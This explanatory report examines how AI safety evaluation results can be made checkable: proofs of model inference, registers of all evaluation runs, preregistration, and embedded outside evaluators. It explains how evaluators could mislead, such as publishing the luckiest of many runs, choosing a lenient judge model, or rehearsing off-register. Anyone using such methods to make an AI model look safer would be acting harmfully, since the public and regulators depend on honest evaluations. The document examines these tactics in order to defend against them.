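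Neither project solves the problem of a remote judge. In the Gemini test, staff of the evaluation institute AVERI graded the outputs, and none of the three tests in the 2025 prototype used a language model as judge. If R1's evaluators ran M and the harness in an enclave but called J over the internet, the attestation would cover the text that Provider B sent back but not the model that produced it. Provider B would need its own enclave for that. Microsoft offers something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the company's confidential service publishes a policy that outsiders can verify, which names the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt.

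### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer. In the system that South and colleagues built in 2024, the developer publishes a digest of the weights. For each test item, the developer's software generates a proof that weights with this digest produce the given output from the given input.

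The largest language model South and colleagues used was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Each generated token needed a separate proof, which took 2,781 seconds. At that speed, proving 500 answers of 300 tokens would take about 13 years on one machine, though many machines could share the work. They called the system extremely slow and didn't consider it usable for frontier models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a nanoGPT of the same size in about 14 seconds on a laptop.

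Proofs now exist for far larger models. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives proofs for open models of about 30 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves time by proving only a random part of each computation.

| Model | Reported cost | Main gap |
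|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times the usual graphics-processor time | At most 1,024 tokens, no random sampling |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the usual time | Repeated proofs eventually reveal the weights |
| Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 parts | A single faulty part escapes detection 98% of the time |

The overhead is a serious problem for a busy service but a small one for an evaluation. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so 500 exchanges of 1,024 tokens would take about 80 minutes. Checking the proofs one after another would take a little over two hours.

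FlashProve wouldn't cover R1, however. R1 uses temperature 1.0 and allows answers of up to 4,096 tokens, but FlashProve covers only deterministic output from a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg adds that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that an answer someone has cut short still passes as a shorter answer. That is a weakness for R1 because the harmful part could come after the cut. Solberg's own system covers whole answers, the stopping rule and random sampling, but it also works on a whole-number version, whose most likely next token matches the original's in only 86.3% of positions. The proof would apply to Provider A's product only if Provider A served that version to customers. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) claims to prove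 answers from closed models without changing how providers run them, but the largest complete demonstration in the abstract seems to be on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Even a perfect proof identifies a model only by its digest. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name", so Provider A would still have to state publicly which digest belongs to M.

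J's input alone can be too long for FlashProve because it includes the grading prompt, the request and M's answer. If J had open weights, Solberg's system could handle the length, but an auditor allowed to see M's answers could instead rerun J on them with a small fraction of the computation, though rounding might change a few borderline verdicts. The easiest way for R1's evaluators to make the grading checkable is therefore to choose a judge with open weights and publish a digest of those weights.

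## Would a register of all runs prevent selective reporting?

R1's record could be complete, signed and entered in a transparency log, and still mislead readers. Suppose the evaluators ran the test ten times and published only R1, the run with the lowest compliance rate. Every field in R1's record would be true, because a record describes one run. The other nine would appear only in a run register, a list of all runs made or planned, including unpublished ones.

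### What picking the best run can achieve

Suppose M's true compliance rate is 6%, so the claim that it is below 5% is false. A run of 500 requests then gives 30 compliant answers on average, but the count varies by chance. The probability of 20 or fewer, which is a measured rate of 4% or less, is

P(X ≤ 20) = Σ C(500, k) · 0.06ᵏ · 0.94⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 20

This comes to 3.1%. With ten independent runs, the probability that at least one has 20 or fewer is 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰, or about 27%. With 22 runs it passes 50%.

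Readers who look at the interval as well as the rate have some protection. For 20 compliant answers, the 95% interval ends at 6.1%, so the run wouldn't support the claim. The interval ends below 5% only with 15 or fewer:

| M's true rate | Result the evaluators want | Chance in one run | Chance in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20 or fewer (rate of 4% or less) | 3.1% | 27% |
| 6% | 15 or fewer (interval ends below 5%) | 0.15% | 1.5% |
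| 5% | 15 or fewer (interval ends below 5%) | 2.0% | 18% |

R1 had only 12. If the true rate were 6%, the best of ten runs would reach 12 about 0.1% of the time, so reporting the luckiest of ten runs is a poor explanation for R1's result. This kind of selection is a serious worry when the true rate is close to the limit, as in the last row.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, with new requests and new answers each time. If the evaluators send the same 500 requests every time, the runs will tend to agree, because M will usually refuse the same ones. The chance of at least one run with 20 or fewer is then between 3.1%, if all ten always agree, and 27%, if they are independent.

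Evaluators can get a more favorable result by varying the configuration than by rerunning the same one and hoping for a lucky result. For example, they could have J, K and J2 grade the same 500 answers and publish only the lowest rate, J's 2.4%.

Readers with all ten records could pool them. At a true rate of 6%, ten independent runs would give about 300 compliant answers out of 5,000, with an interval from 5.4% to 6.7%. The runs the evaluators hid would have been enough to refute the claim.

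### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A developer could test many private variants of a model there and publish the score of only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources of data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They found 10 private variants from Google, 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and none from academic labs.

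How much a developer gains from this is disputed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues drew the variants' true strengths from a distribution and took the highest resulting score. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same distribution, since testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. LMArena, which operates the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

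The researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operator, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which developed these models and competes in the ranking.)

LMArena replied that the two identical models' intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by keeping the higher score. The intervals extend about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical submissions would score about 15 points too high on average, rising to about 20 points for the best of 27. These figures are much closer to the operator's estimate than to 100 points.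 In practice, variants also differ in quality, so part of any larger gain would be a real improvement.

LMArena's better argument is that the published model keeps collecting votes, so its lucky early votes gradually lose their influence. The operator also promised to mark a score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer tested more than 10 variants at once. This works for a ranking that never stops collecting data, but R1's count will always be 12. If a company trains ten versions of M and releases the one with the lowest compliance rate, that may be a sensible choice, but the winning score is probably too low. The company needs to run the chosen version again on new requests.

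Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the operator's first replies ignored the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well developers are doing. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, which would make the ranking a register of its own tests. They also want the site to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and developers to disclose how many they tested.

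Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so this case doesn't show how often selection affects safety results. Outsiders would struggle to find out from developers' safety reports. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, says that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about whether the model took other, unreported tests. The Evaluation Cards website by Reuel and colleagues treats silence about a safety test as information in itself. But without a list of runs, a reader can't tell whether silence means that nobody ran the test or that the result was bad.

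### Registration in medicine

Drug developers have the same incentive to report good results. According to Carro and colleagues, companies and researchers frequently hid or played down evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and get regulators to approve them, before the trial starts.

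Psychology and other sciences have a looser version called preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a public repository that timestamps them. They link to this plan from their article so reviewers can compare the two. They may depart from the plan or explore the data, as long as they say so. Carro and colleagues conclude from earlier research that these practices tend to reduce false positives.

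Comparing the plan with the publication can reveal missing outcomes and switched outcomes. Suppose the plan for R1 names one outcome, the share of 500 requests that M complies with, as judged by J. If the evaluators never publish that share, the outcome is missing. If they instead publish the share of answers that J rates as severely harmful, they have switched outcomes. Registration doesn't prevent either, but it lets readers check the publication against the plan, and it has little effect if nobody does.

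Registering AI runs is harder than registering clinical trials in one respect, because a run can take place without many people knowing. A trial needs patients, doctors and months of work, while R1 took 40 minutes and could have been done by one person. An evaluator could easily finish a run, look at the result, and then register the run as if it were still planned.

### A design for AI runs

The harness should therefore make the entry itself. Before it sends the first request, it submits the plan to the register, which returns a consecutive number and the time. The plan contains the run's purpose, the claim it is meant to test, the number of requests, the rule for analysing them, and the model, dataset, judge and settings. If the register doesn't return a number, the harness doesn't start. When the run ends, the harness adds its status and the digest of the run record. An entry that never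 gets a final status stays visible as an unexplained run.

An invented register for the work around R1 might look like this:

| Number | Purpose | Link to other runs | Status | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Development | None | Finished | 3 of 50 |
| 42 | Final | None | Cancelled: "token cap too low" | 11 of 180 |
| 43 | Final | Restarts 42 | Failed: Provider A offline | 0 of 9 |
| 44 (R1) | Final | Restarts 43 | Finished | 12 of 500 |
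| 45 | New grading by K | Uses the answers of 44 | Finished | 16 of 500 |

Run 42 is worth asking about, because if M's true rate is 2.4%, 11 or more compliant answers out of 180 would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The stated reason doesn't explain the high count either, since a low token cap would tend to lower it. The evaluators may have a good explanation, such as a wrong system prompt, but without the register nobody would have known to ask. The register has to keep partial results because otherwise evaluators could watch the count and cancel every run that starts badly.

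The links also keep readers from reading too much into extra runs. Run 45 isn't independent evidence about M, because K graded the same 500 answers as J, so a reader shouldn't count them twice. Run 43 failed after nine requests for a reason unrelated to the answers, so it is no cause for concern. A retry that repeats only some of the requests also needs a link and a list of those requests.

The register should number its entries consecutively, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap. It should also be a transparency log, so that its operator can't renumber the entries undetected.

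Most of this information can stay private at first. The register could immediately show each entry's number, time, purpose and status, with a salted digest of the plan. It would publish the plan and the result when the company releases M, or after a year if it doesn't. An auditor could see everything from the start.

### What exists so far

*PREP-Eval* comes closest to such a register for planning. It divides an evaluation into six phases and asks evaluators to register it twice. At the end of the third phase, before the main data collection, they submit their plan to a repository that timestamps it. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report explaining every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues argue that early public registration discourages people from registering finished work as a plan, because reviewers might ask for changes that are no longer possible.

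The protocol registers projects, though, and one project can include any number of runs. Unless the plan for R1 fixes how many times the evaluators will run the test, they can follow it and still choose which of ten results to report. Registration can also be private, so a team could register ten plans and reveal only the one that worked. A public count of entries would expose this.

Carro and colleagues don't provide a repository and leave open who should run one. They consider the protocol unsuitable for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine tests. They demonstrate it on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so there is no evidence yet of how evaluators behave when they have to commit in advance. They report that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration and has said that this speeds up its work.

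Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. A funding page for one such system, *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, reports that the preregistration field in Evaluation Cards was filled in for 0.0% of 635 tests. The page is seeking money for a tool that would fill this gap. The figure gives no evidence that preregistration is common, though an empty field doesn't prove that no plan exists.

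Every Eval Ever deals with the period after publication. Once the database accepts a record, nobody may change its contents or delete it:

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| A small error, such as a misspelt model name | The contributor adds a corrected record, and the two records point to each other |
| Faulty source data | The maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but keep it |
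| Two valid runs disagree | Both stay, and the maintainers don't decide which is right |
| Someone contests a result | The maintainers can mark it as disputed and link to the discussion |

Batzner and colleagues describe these rules for corrections as a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed a contribution. The rules would prevent the kind of retraction developers could make on Chatbot Arena. They would also help a company that cites R1 in its safety argument. If the mark is part of the record's file, adding it changes the file's digest, so the company's next check of the argument would raise an alarm.

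But contributors decide what to submit after seeing the result. If R1's evaluators submitted one run of ten, the database would keep that run permanently and contain no trace of the other nine. Its record identifiers are random, so an unsubmitted run leaves no gap in the numbering. OpenEval, a repository of more than 8 million individual model responses, has the same limitation. It records when each item entered the collection, which is after the run.

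A list of finished results can't show which runs are missing, so somebody has to look inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. By mid-October, six METR employees had roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public.

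NDTV doesn't mention a list of all evaluation runs in its account of the terms. METR might find unpublished runs in the internal logs, depending on which logs it can see and how long Anthropic keeps them. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

The arrangement is also voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies also run a joint business group. An evaluator in that position has a reason not to press for runs that the company would prefer not to disclose.

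### Thousands of trial runs

Developers test unfinished models constantly, so a register of all runs could contain several thousand entries and make the few that matter hard to find. A large total also means little. If a company tested 3,000 early versions of M, that is no reason to doubt a single final run of the finished model. Storage would not be a problem, since 10,000 entries of one kilobyte each fit into 10 megabytes.

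The purpose field solves most of this problem, provided evaluators have to fill it in before the run. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will assess the final model. The register could publish only a count of the development runs. Evaluators must not be able to relabel a development run after seeing a good result, or they would call every run "development" and promote the best one. If a development run goes well, they should register a final run with new requests.

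### Runs on other machines

A more serious objection is that no register can list runs that bypass it. An evaluator can install an unmodified harness on another computer, run R1's test ten times, and register only the eleventh attempt.

If the eleventh run uses new requests, the ten rehearsals don't affect its result. At a true rate of 6%, it still has a 3.1% chance of 20 or fewer compliant answers. Rehearsals help mainly when the evaluators can reuse the requests, because then they know roughly what the registered run will show. An independent party should therefore draw the requests from a secret pool after the evaluators have registered the plan. The register still wouldn't detect rehearsals, but they would be much less useful to the evaluators.

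Rehearsals would still have some value, since they could show the evaluators that judge J is more lenient than judge K. New requests don't prevent this, but the record shows that J was chosen, and a critic can give the answers to another judge. A company could also rehearse, dislike the result, and never register a final run. A regulator or customer could then refuse to accept a safety argument without a registered final run.

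Auditors can also look for hidden runs. R1's 1,000 calls appear on the bills from Provider A and Provider B, and a developer that tests its own model leaves traces in its computing logs. Six people can't read everything, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicts that METR's team will spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. With a register, they could pick 60 evaluation jobs at random from the computing logs and check whether each is registered. If 5% of all jobs are unregistered, they will find at least one 95% of the time. If only one job in 1,000 is unregistered, the chance is 6%. Sampling can therefore show that a developer often hides runs, but it would probably miss a single hidden run.

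### Trade secrets

Companies will object that a register reveals their plans. Even if the entries had no content, a burst of final runs would suggest that a release is close. The names of the tests could show competitors what a company is working on. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that developers have valid reasons to test unreleased models anonymously.

The worry about selective reporting extends to negotiations over embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Within days, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the description of it seeking strict control didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights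 over the full text of reports. One person who knew about earlier dealings pointed out that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Companies could address most of this objection by delaying publication. If a company published the number of its runs quarterly instead of immediately, it would hide the timing of a release. After the release, the case for secrecy is much weaker. If a company publishes R1 to show that M is safe, competitors learn little more from being told that there were four other final runs of the same test, with their compliance rates. Readers need those numbers to interpret R1, so the company shouldn't be able to withhold them permanently.
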